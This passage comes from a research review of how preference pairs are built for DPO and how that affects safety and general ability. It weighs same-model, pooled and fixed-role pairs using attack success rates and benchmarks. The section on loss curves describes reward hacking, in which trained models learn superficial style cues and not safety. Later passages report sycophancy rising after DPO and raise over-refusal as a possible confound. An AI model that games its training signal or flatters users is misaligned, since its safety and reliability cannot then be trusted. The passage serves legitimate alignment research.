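| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 0 | 47.72% |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | −8 | 43.84% |

Always preferring the longer response would be right on about 82% of the Qwen3-4B pairs, but little better than chance on the judged pool and no better than chance on the OLMo2-7B pairs. Fixed roles therefore create a length cue only if the two generators' responses differ in length, and those of the OLMo2 models hardly do.

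Curci and colleagues looked for other cues in responses to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and described each response by 11 formatting features. Ten are yes-or-no features: a boxed answer, hash marks before the answer, calculator annotations, two styles of displayed equation, a bold "answer:" label, a plain "answer:" label, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text. The eleventh is the number of backslashes and dollar signs used to typeset mathematics. The features do not include the response's length or whether its answer is correct.

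They trained a logistic regression on these features to separate chosen from rejected responses and reported its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response gets a higher classifier score than a randomly drawn rejected one, with ties counting as half. If $s$ is the classifier's score,

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(y_c)>s(y_r)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(y_c)=s(y_r)\big)$$

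where the two responses can come from different prompts. Suppose three chosen responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three rejected ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response scores higher in seven of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.78. A classifier that has learned nothing gets 0.5, and one that ranks every chosen response above every rejected one gets 1.

The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo2 pair with little difference in length and 100% for a second pair. Curci and colleagues split the data into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four (five-fold cross-validation). They kept all responses to a prompt in the same part, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt it had seen in training. For one yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals the single-feature accuracy from the theory above, so a feature would reach 83% if it were 66 percentage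 points more common in one set of responses than in the other.

Perfect separation is probably not typical, because Curci and colleagues picked the second pair to show how extreme the bias can become. They give no AUROC for the judged pool or for same-model pairs. Their measurements show a weaker length cue in the pool than in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but not how much pooling weakens the formatting cues.

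The sampling temperature may also have inflated these figures. Curci and colleagues generated every response at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each token's probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so likely tokens become much more likely. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer contains a list, and that at a temperature of 1 one generator produces a list 60% of the time and the other 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, these rates become 88% and 12%, and the accuracy of the list feature rises from 0.60 to 0.88.

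The effect on whole responses may be smaller. When Sun and colleagues asked a classifier which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had produced a response, it was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so temperature is only modestly detectable from a text. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, also lists decoding settings among the factors that affect attribution. But Modarres and colleagues found a strong trace when sampling at 1.0, so a low temperature is not necessary for one.

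### Separability and safety data

Wang and colleagues compared a fixed-role dataset with same-model pairs. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to score chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model to be trained wrote the rejected ones, the scores clustered tightly around 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. When the model to be trained wrote both and a reward model ranked them, the scores overlapped much more.

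Wang and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy, its features or whether they tested it on new responses. A linear classifier with enough features can separate its training data even when the labels are random. But it would then have separated both datasets cleanly, so the contrast between them is still informative.

Some differences between generators are visible without a classifier. In a related dataset, the chosen responses came from an existing safety dataset and the rejected ones from the model to be trained. The rejected responses were much longer on average, whereas chosen responses are usually the longer ones. Some rejected responses also contained stray text, such as speaker labels and markers for empty input. The chosen and rejected responses also differed in how relevant GPT-4 rated them to their prompts. Correcting these differences one at a time did not make the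 trained models appreciably safer, so none of them alone explains the poor results.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate after training, with one point for each combination of six models and six or seven datasets. The loss is low when chosen and rejected responses are easy to separate. The researchers describe a curve on which the safest models come from moderately separable data. In their account, a model learns surface features when the data are too easy to separate, and the safety signal is too weak or inconsistent when they are too hard to separate.

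The first half of this claim has better evidence than the second. Training on data with GPT-4o's responses as chosen produced high attack success rates in five of the six models, and the classifier separated those data almost perfectly. But same-model pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models, so any less separable datasets that gave worse results must be of another kind, most likely pooled pairs. Pooled pairs also differ from same-model pairs in the number of generators, the quality gap and the distance from the trained model, so low separability may not be the cause of their higher attack success rates.

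The points are also not fully independent, because the same few recipes recur for every model. A recipe that harms safety for a reason unrelated to separability will add a bad point in each of the six series. Each attack success rate is measured on 100 test requests, so a model with a true rate of 10% could easily score anywhere from 4% to 16%. A stronger test would vary separability while keeping the generator and the selector fixed.

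### Cues left in same-model pairs

Two samples from one model should be impossible to tell apart if no selector has sorted them. Even when Sun and colleagues drew responses from Llama-3.1-8B with different sampling methods, a classifier identified the method with 50.0% to 59.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. If chosen and rejected responses in same-model pairs can be told apart much more accurately than this, the difference has to come from how the selector sorted them, whether by quality or by a superficial preference.

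Response length gives some indication of which response human selectors chose. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen response is longer in 58% of the pairs in a version of Anthropic's HH dataset. One model wrote most but not all of that dataset, so the figure is only an indirect measurement for same-model pairs. The length cue was still slightly larger than in Curci and colleagues' judged pool, where the figure is 55.25%, although the prompts and selectors also differ.

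Choosing pairs with a reward model can leave a similar cue in the data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs of one fine-tuned model with a reward model trained on the HH data and found a strong correlation between score and length. If this also holds among responses to the same prompt, a developer who uses such a reward model to pair the best sample with the worst will mostly pair a long response with a short one. Newer reward models may be less biased toward length, and the developer can check by counting how often the chosen response is longer.

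### Quality differences and unused cues

Chosen and rejected responses can be easy to tell apart because they differ in the behavior the data is meant to teach. Suppose one model sometimes refuses harmful requests and sometimes complies, and the selector always chooses the refusal. A classifier that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would separate the two sides almost perfectly, even though both responses in each pair come from the same model and the labels are correct. Wang and colleagues' classifier may have picked up differences of this sort between GPT-4o and the smaller models, as well as differences in style.

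Curci and colleagues' formatting features avoid much of this problem because they leave out the content. However, some of the features are ways of marking the final answer, which a prompt may require. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker the task requires should appear in both responses and so carry no information about the label. This assumes that both models follow the instruction. If the larger model does so more reliably, the marker will separate the responses because of a real difference in quality. Repeating the test on pairs where both answers are correct and in the required format could check for this.

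A cue can also be present without affecting training. For example, Curci and colleagues' length-normalised loss should weaken the influence of the length cue in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. They did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, because they considered this impractical for a large dataset whose spurious features vary across domains. Their measurements show that formatting was available as a shortcut on mathematics prompts, but not whether the trained models used it.

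Other experiments show that models do learn such cues when the training data contains them. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how confidently reward models ranked each training pair over several rounds of training. The most confident predictions followed length, and in the great majority of the confidently wrong ones, the reward model had favoured a response because of its length. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on responses from either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier could then tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. This fine-tuning was direct imitation, not preference training, but it shows that a model readily picks up the style of the model that wrote its training responses.

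## Safety training: one model's responses against several models'

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the source of preference pairs affects how safe a model becomes. They trained six models on the same prompts, with pairs made in seven ways, and measured how often each trained model complied with harmful requests (the attack success rate). Same-model pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. The size of that advantage, and how much of it comes from using a single generator, depend on which of the other methods same-model pairs are compared with.

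### The training experiment

The six models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, two versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Half of the 100,000 examples came from UltraFeedback and half from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, so the models had some safety training before training on preference pairs.

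Wang and colleagues then used 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF to build a set of pairs with each recipe. For the same-model pairs, the model to be trained generated several responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A reward model also selected the mixed-model pairs, which came from two pools of responses. The smaller pool held responses from all six models in the experiment, and the larger one added responses from GPT-4o and four larger open models, such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

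In three recipes, the model to be trained always wrote the rejected response, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the preferred side of the original dataset. A final recipe kept SafeRLHF's own human-labelled pairs, whose responses came from Alpaca-derived models of three sizes.

All the models were then trained with DPO for three passes over the data, with $\beta=0.1$. They were tested on the first 100 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

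| How the pairs were made | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, ranked by reward model | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| 11-model pool, ranked by reward model | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original pairs, labelled by people | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
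| Six-model pool, ranked by reward model | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o over trained model | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model over trained model | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Dataset's preferred response over trained model | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

The biggest gap in the table is between the three fixed-role recipes, which average 54% to 57%, and the other four, which average 14% to 28%. In those four, a person or a reward model compared the responses before labelling them, but not in the fixed-role recipes. The number of generators explains at most the smaller differences within the upper group.

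### One model against a pool

Comparing same-model pairs with pooled pairs best isolates the effect of the number of generators, because a reward model ranks the responses in both cases. The average attack success rate was 8 percentage points lower with same-model pairs than with the 11-model pool, and 14 points lower than with the six-model pool.

Two other differences remain, one of which is the number of candidates per prompt. The pools offered six or eleven if each model supplied one response, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many responses the trained model wrote for itself. An unequal number could move the result in either direction, because extra candidates widen the quality gap but also magnify selector bias.

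The other difference is how much of the data is on-policy. The trained model writes every response in the same-model pairs. In a six-model pool with one response from each model, each model writes one response in a third of the pairs on average, and never both. The experiment has no recipe in which a single other model wrote both responses, so it cannot separate the effect of a shared generator from the effect of training on the model's own text.

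Comparing the pools gives little reason to think that adding generators is harmful. Going from six models to eleven lowered the average attack success rate from 28% to 22%. The five extra models were stronger and added candidates, so the chosen responses may have been better or differed more clearly from the rejected ones. The improvement outweighed any harm from nearly doubling the number of writing styles.

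Sampling error also limits these comparisons. A rate of 30% measured on 100 requests has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, and the margin for the difference between two such rates is about 13. By this standard, the advantage of same-model pairs over the 11-model pool is clear only for the two Llama models, where it is 15 and 14 points. For Qwen2-7B it is 3 points, or 27 successful attacks against 30. Both versions of Qwen2-7B answered the same requests, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But even if the 30 included all of the 27, the two versions would differ on only three requests, and if they were equally safe, all three would favor the same version a quarter of the time by chance.

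The results for the six models are stronger evidence together than separately. Same-model pairs did better for all six, by an average of 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 if the results are independent. They are not fully independent, because every model was tested on the same 100 requests. Wang and colleagues also report only one result for each model and recipe, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The advantage of same-model pairs over the fixed-role recipes is much more robust. Against the GPT-4o pairs it ranges from 29 to 49 points, well beyond sampling error for every model.

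Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from the harmless-base part of HH-RLHF and again found that same-model pairs produced the safest models. They report these results only in a chart. The repeat makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to SafeRLHF's prompts.

### Refusal phrases and harm scores

The appendix reports a second measure, the keyword attack success rate, which partly reverses the ranking. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". On this measure, the 11-model pool does better than same-model pairs for five of the six models and ties for the sixth.

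| Trained model | Average harm score, same-model pairs | Average harm score, 11-model pool | No refusal phrase, same-model pairs | No refusal phrase, 11-model pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.88 | 2.53 | 66% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.89 | 2.33 | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 28% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.39 | 2.46 | 61% | 51% |
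| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.40 | 2.78 | 59% | 56% |
| Average | 1.83 | 2.13 | 54% | 36% |

The two measures conflict most for Mistral-7B v0.3. GPT-4o rated its two versions almost equally harmless, with average scores of 1.30 and 1.32. Yet 88% of the pool-trained version's answers contained a refusal phrase, compared with 32% for the version trained on same-model pairs. The latter must often have avoided harm without using any phrase on the list.

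Keyword matching can be badly wrong. Mistral-7B v0.1 trained on the six-model pool has a keyword rate of 89% but an average harm score of 1.15, which means GPT-4o gave at least 94 of the 100 answers a 1, the lowest possible score. If the two measures cover the same answers, at least 83 of them contained no refusal phrase and still scored 1. *SafeSteer* (2026), which studies a different safety method, also adds a judge model to its phrase matching, to correct for refusals the phrase list misses and answers it wrongly counts as refusals.

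In one published example, two Llama-2-7B models refuse the same harmful request. The one trained on the 11-model pool begins "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", and the one trained on same-model pairs begins "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform". GPT-4o scores the second as less harmful, but a keyword list of apologies and first-person phrases is much more likely to detect the first. The 11-model pool includes GPT-4o and several large chat models, which probably refuse in stock phrases. A model trained on their responses may pick up those phrases, which would make its keyword score depend partly on which models wrote the training data.

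The harm scores are therefore the better evidence, and their averages favour same-model pairs for all six models. But counting only answers that scored 5 misses partial compliance. Llama-2-7B trained on same-model pairs gave ten answers that scored 5, and its average of 1.88 implies that at least 16 others scored between 2 and 4. A score of 5 also doesn't always mean that an answer would help someone do harm. In the published example, the model trained on the original human-labelled pairs got a 5 for an answer that only described, in general terms, what it had been asked to produce.

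The judge, GPT-4o, also wrote some of the training data and may favour text that resembles its own. This bias should have helped the models trained on GPT-4o's responses, so it cannot explain why they were among the least safe. It might have raised the scores for the 11-model pool, in which case the true advantage of same-model pairs is a little larger than measured.

### Loss curves

Wang and colleagues explain the failure of the GPT-4o pairs as a form of reward hacking, in which the model lowers its training loss by using superficial features without learning to be safe. Their main evidence is that when GPT-4o's responses were chosen and the trained model's own were rejected, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and stayed there. With same-model pairs, it remained fairly high and declined slowly.

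A slight shift towards GPT-4o's writing style could produce such a drop without changing whether the model refuses. A loss below 0.02 requires a margin of 4, which at $\beta=0.1$ means that the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 40. If each response is 200 tokens long, the policy can achieve this by making every token of the chosen response about 10% more likely and every token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

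At the stated batch size of eight, three passes over 10,000 pairs take 3,750 steps, so nearly all of the training on the GPT-4o pairs happened when their margins were already too wide for further training on them to change the model much.

A low loss and the classifier's success on these datasets both show only that the chosen and rejected responses differ, and that difference could be in safety or in style. Reward hacking is plausible because a very low loss came with a high attack success rate.

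That combination can occur even without a second generator. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a DPO run in which a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model was trained on pairs it had generated itself. Training accuracy reached about 100%, but the model's freely generated answers did not change, even on prompts from the training set. An earlier run on pairs from an existing dataset had also failed. The dataset was small and the check covered only four training prompts, so this is more a warning about loss curves than a result about generators. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, regard severe overfitting as a general problem of safety training with DPO. They attribute it to the policy understanding one response in a pair better than the other, and they adjust how strongly training acts on each response.

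### Length, format and relevance

If the trained models relied on a superficial cue, removing it should make them safer. Wang and colleagues tested this with the pairs that contrast the dataset's preferred response with the trained model's own. They started from an attack success rate of 51%, which matches the figure for Llama-2-7B, and made one change at a time.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
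|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Removed stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Kept only pairs whose responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

All of these results are within sampling error of 51%, including the 9-point rise after the formatting was cleaned up. The test could still have detected a large improvement. If one of the three cues had caused most of the problem, correcting it should have lowered the rate towards the 22% that the original pairs gave for Llama-2-7B.

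The controls are too weak to rule out length and formatting completely. Matching average lengths can still leave length as a cue. If every chosen response had 100 words, while half the rejected ones had 50 and half had 150, the averages would be equal but length would still identify the chosen response every time. Each control also leaves the other cues in place, and a policy that loses one can switch to another. Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually identify which model wrote a response from its words alone, so any provenance shortcut is probably spread across vocabulary and phrasing, where simple cleaning would not remove it.

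### Labels that ignore safety

The controls could also have failed for a reason that involves no shortcut. A fixed-role recipe labels the trained model's response as rejected whatever it contains. These models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples, so some of their responses were probably refusals. If GPT-4o gave a careful but substantive answer to the same prompt, the pair would train the model to refuse less. The dataset's preferred response can cause the same problem, since it may only be the less harmful of two harmful answers. Equalising length, formatting or relevance would not correct such pairs.

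One comparison in Wang and colleagues' results supports either a problem of this kind or a provenance shortcut, but does not distinguish between them. The original human-labelled pairs and the pairs in the last row of the first table have the same chosen responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the trained model's own raises the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%, so the chosen responses cannot be the only cause. The replacement meant that the two sides came from recognisably different sources, and it also discarded the human judgement about which response was safer.

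Wang and colleagues list a recipe in which a reward model picks the winner between GPT-4o and the trained model, but they report no safety results for it. If this recipe brought the attack success rate close to that of the pools, the fixed labels would be the main problem, although letting either model win also weakens the provenance shortcut. Wang and colleagues also give no attack success rates from before DPO, so the fixed-role pairs may have made the models less safe or may have failed to make them safer.

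Giving each model a fixed role can work when the labels are right. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs much like the GPT-4o ones, with Google's Gemini always writing the chosen response and the Llama model always writing the rejected one. But in these pairs, every chosen response was a successful refusal and every rejected response was a harmful answer. On about 2,000 prompts about demographic groups that had not appeared in training, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. On a type of attack left out of training, it rose from 6% to 39%.

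That study did not compare its results with training on same-model pairs, which might have worked even better. In its pairs, one model always wrote the preferred response and another always wrote the rejected one, which makes the provenance shortcut strongest. The trained model still became much safer on unfamiliar prompts, so a shortcut in the data does not by itself prevent safety training from working.

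The weakness of same-model pairs is that they provide a safety signal only if the model's own responses to a prompt differ in safety. If a model refuses harmful requests 10% of the time, the chance of getting at least one refusal and one harmful answer is 18% with two samples, 34% with four, and 57% with eight. When the samples don't include both, they are usually all harmful, so the response the reward model labels as chosen is harmful too.

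Developers can screen out such pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model family, samples four responses per prompt from the model being trained and has a judge model score each one for safety from 1 to 5. It keeps a pair only if the best response scores above 3 and beats the worst by at least 1 point, and drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also samples all responses from the current policy, but scores helpfulness and harm with two separate models so that selection can weigh one against the other.

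### Refusals from inside and outside the model

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) contains the closest independent comparison, which changes who wrote the chosen response while keeping its content roughly constant. In both kinds of safety pairs it compares, the model wrote the rejected response. The chosen response was a refusal written either by a person or by the model itself, after a system prompt had told it to refuse.

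Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned. Training on its own refusals taught it to turn down unsafe requests without either side effect. The developers attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. The human refusals had high perplexity, so training had to change the model more to make them likely.

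This agrees with Wang and colleagues that a model's own responses are better for safety training, but the outside responses caused the opposite problem. Models trained on GPT-4o's responses complied too often, whereas Index SLM refused too often. The chosen responses probably explain the difference. Index SLM's were all refusals, so a model that overlearned them would refuse too much, while GPT-4o's were whatever it happened to answer.

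Both experiments change the number of generators and the distance from the trained model at the same time. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) offers some evidence on distance alone, though it uses distillation instead of preference pairs. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher's safety training had begun in pretraining, and the student learned on text written either by itself or by the teacher. Learning on its own text made the student more robust to attacks, while learning on the teacher's text could leave it less robust than ordinary safety training did.

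Distillation has no chosen and rejected responses, so the student has no preference label to predict from which model wrote the text. It still did better on its own text. Part of the advantage of same-model pairs in Wang and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from the pairs being on-policy. If so, that part would disappear if another model wrote both responses.

### Results on general benchmarks

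Wang and colleagues describe the harm from mixed generators as specific to safety. To compare general ability, they trained a second set of models on pairs made in the same ways from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then tested them on five multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Across the six models, every recipe averages 56% or 57%.

Some individual scores changed more than these averages did. After training on GPT-4o's responses, Mistral-7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 47% after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with misconceptions, it scored 50% compared with 39%, so the loss and the gain nearly cancel in the average.

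TruthfulQA scores also differ consistently between recipes. Same-model pairs average 46%, the original pairs 49% and the GPT-4o pairs 52%. Both pools also average 46%, so using a single generator does not explain the lower score. The reward model's preferences are a more likely cause, because a reward model ranked the responses for the same-model pairs and both pools.

The benchmarks don't measure whether safety training made the models worse at other tasks, because the benchmarked models were trained on UltraFeedback prompts, not the safety pairs. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the safety-trained models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a better safety policy, and test sets such as XSTest check for excessive refusal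 with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Without such a test, it is unclear whether excessive caution explains some of the advantage of same-model pairs.

Multiple-choice tests are also a poor way to detect the effects of preference training, which mainly changes how a model writes its answers. Models with similar scores can still differ greatly in their open-ended responses. The claim that only safety suffers is also doubtful because Curci and colleagues found that fixed-role pairs gave worse results than judged pools on general tasks too.

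## General ability: fixed model pairs against larger pools

Fixed-role pairs gave poor results in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, but there is good evidence that they can improve general ability. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model always wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model the rejected one. The trained model did as well as one trained on a judged pool of much stronger responses. Curci and colleagues later tried the method with other models, and it did much worse than training on a judged pool.

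### The delta learning hypothesis

A model usually needs examples better than its own responses to improve by imitation. According to the delta learning hypothesis, preference training can improve a model without them, as long as one response in each pair is better than the other. The delta is this difference in quality.

Geng and colleagues first saw the effect in UltraFeedback. They removed all responses from models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5. The responses came from a pool of models and GPT-4 had ranked them, so the experiment shows that weak responses can be useful, but not that it is enough to always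 prefer one fixed model's responses over another's.

A second experiment did fix which model's responses were chosen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels swapped, the average fell to 63.2 instead. The gain is small, but learning from responses better than its own cannot explain it, because the trained model wrote all the chosen responses itself.

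The largest effect came from same-model pairs. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with exactly two or exactly three bold section headings, then trained the same model to prefer three. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training, 4.4 after training to imitate the three-heading answers, and 81.1 after DPO. In one published example, the DPO-trained model put almost every word in bold. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings barely changed the average, which was 6.1.

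Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn the direction of a difference and go far beyond the examples. It also shows that a consistent stylistic cue can do serious damage even when a single model writes both responses, since one extra heading per pair was enough to ruin the trained model's formatting.

### Two small models against a judged pool

The main experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models. Its developers had collected responses from a pool of strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the responses with those of two small models from one family. The response from the larger of these two models was always the chosen one.

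| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 76.0 | 46.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 67.4 | 79.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 68.8 | 81.5 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 69.4 | 83.4 | 57.7 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pool | 69.8 | 84.2 | 56.1 | 63.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B itself averages 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training. The Qwen2.5 pairs' 0.4-point lead over the judged pool means little, because the best run used the most successful of five random seeds, a practice Tülu 3's developers also followed. The two datasets are best regarded as equally good. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen2.5 pairs and to 54.8 with its original judged data.

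Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between paired responses should be by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each Qwen model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the trained model worse than it was before training. Training on these pairs lowered the probability of both responses. Both were much better than the trained model's own responses, so it may have learned to avoid good answers.

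GPT-4o also relabelled the pairs from Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5B, and agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. This tests the provenance shortcut because only the labels changed. A learner that recognises the 3B model's responses can predict every label under the size rule, but only about four in five of GPT-4o's labels. The average fell slightly with the weaker shortcut, from 63.4 to 62.9. However, the shortcut was still strong, and GPT-4o's labels may have added a length cue, since the resulting model wrote answers about 200 characters longer on one benchmark.

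The size rule worked less well for safety. On six safety benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-3B pairs lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average from 93.2 to 85.5, while the judged pool lowered it to 87.3. Qwen2.5-3B is easier to trick into harmful answers than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so always choosing the larger model's response may have trained the policy to prefer less safe answers.

### The logistic-regression result

Geng and colleagues also prove, in a much simpler setting, that delta learning can work. Each model has a vector of weights $\theta$, and its answer to a yes-or-no question is the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs. A perfect model has weights $\theta^*$. A model's strength $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$, and its accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

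One teacher supplies the chosen answer to each question and a weaker teacher supplies the rejected one. When they agree, the two answers cancel and the student learns nothing. Averaged over all questions, training moves the student in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however weak both are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. With $\alpha_0$ for the student's strength, the student begins to improve if

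$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ is the student's own error, meaning the part of its direction at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the same part of $v$. With many input dimensions, randomly drawn errors are almost at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

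In this example, if all the errors are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, because the student would eventually point in the direction of $v$ alone.

The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but a generator's style is systematic. Curci and colleagues argue that a fixed pair therefore introduces the same bias throughout the dataset. Errors that both teachers share do cancel, which is a reason to take both from one family. If one teacher supplied both answers, $v$ would be zero, so the theorem does not cover same-model pairs. In those pairs, a selector has to create the difference.

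### Olmo 3 and reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (2025) applied delta learning on a large scale to train open models. It reports that imitating some responses no longer helped, but pairing them with much worse ones recovered a training signal. For the reasoning model, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

Another Olmo 3 dataset combines both approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers showed that the size-labelled and judged pairs provide complementary signals and that neither is strictly better.

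Training on size-labelled pairs may make models more sycophantic, which ability benchmarks can miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model agrees with users when it should not. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this rate more than doubled after DPO. The rate was higher after training on size-labelled pairs alone than after training on judged pairs alone.

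*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model. One set of mathematics pairs had s1-7B's solutions as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, with the correct one as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected. The two sets led to similar gains in mathematics.

This is a rare comparison of fixed-role pairs with same-model pairs on general ability, although the same-model pairs were off-policy. DeepSeek-R1 is also much stronger than s1-7B, and checking answers identifies the better response more reliably than comparing model sizes. The same-model pairs therefore had better responses, better labels and no provenance shortcut, yet they did not clearly perform better, possibly because two solutions by the same model differ less in quality.

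Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected generator and paired it with increasingly strong chosen generators. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but results on other sciences and programming kept improving. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions in how well their steps followed from each other grew from 0.96 points on a five-point scale with s1-7B to about 2 with the strongest generators. Three of the chosen generators came from the Nemotron family and probably differed more in style from s1-3B than the larger s1 models did. If this strengthened the provenance shortcut, the effect did not outweigh the benefit of the wider gap.

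In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used pairs in which Nemotron-4B wrote both responses, and tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Each combination raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when incorrect answers were preferred to correct ones. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. But incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so part of the gain may be a general effect of the training. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, swapping the labels made the model worse.

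Model size is also an imperfect guide to which response is better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks labels that prefer the larger model's response against known answers. Judged by those answers, one response was better than the other in only 18% to 24% of pairs, and in most of the rest both were wrong. When one was better, it came from the larger model in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on tasks for AI agents, but in only about 66% on reasoning tasks. In one case, training a stronger model on pairs from a 7B and a 3B model of the same family lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

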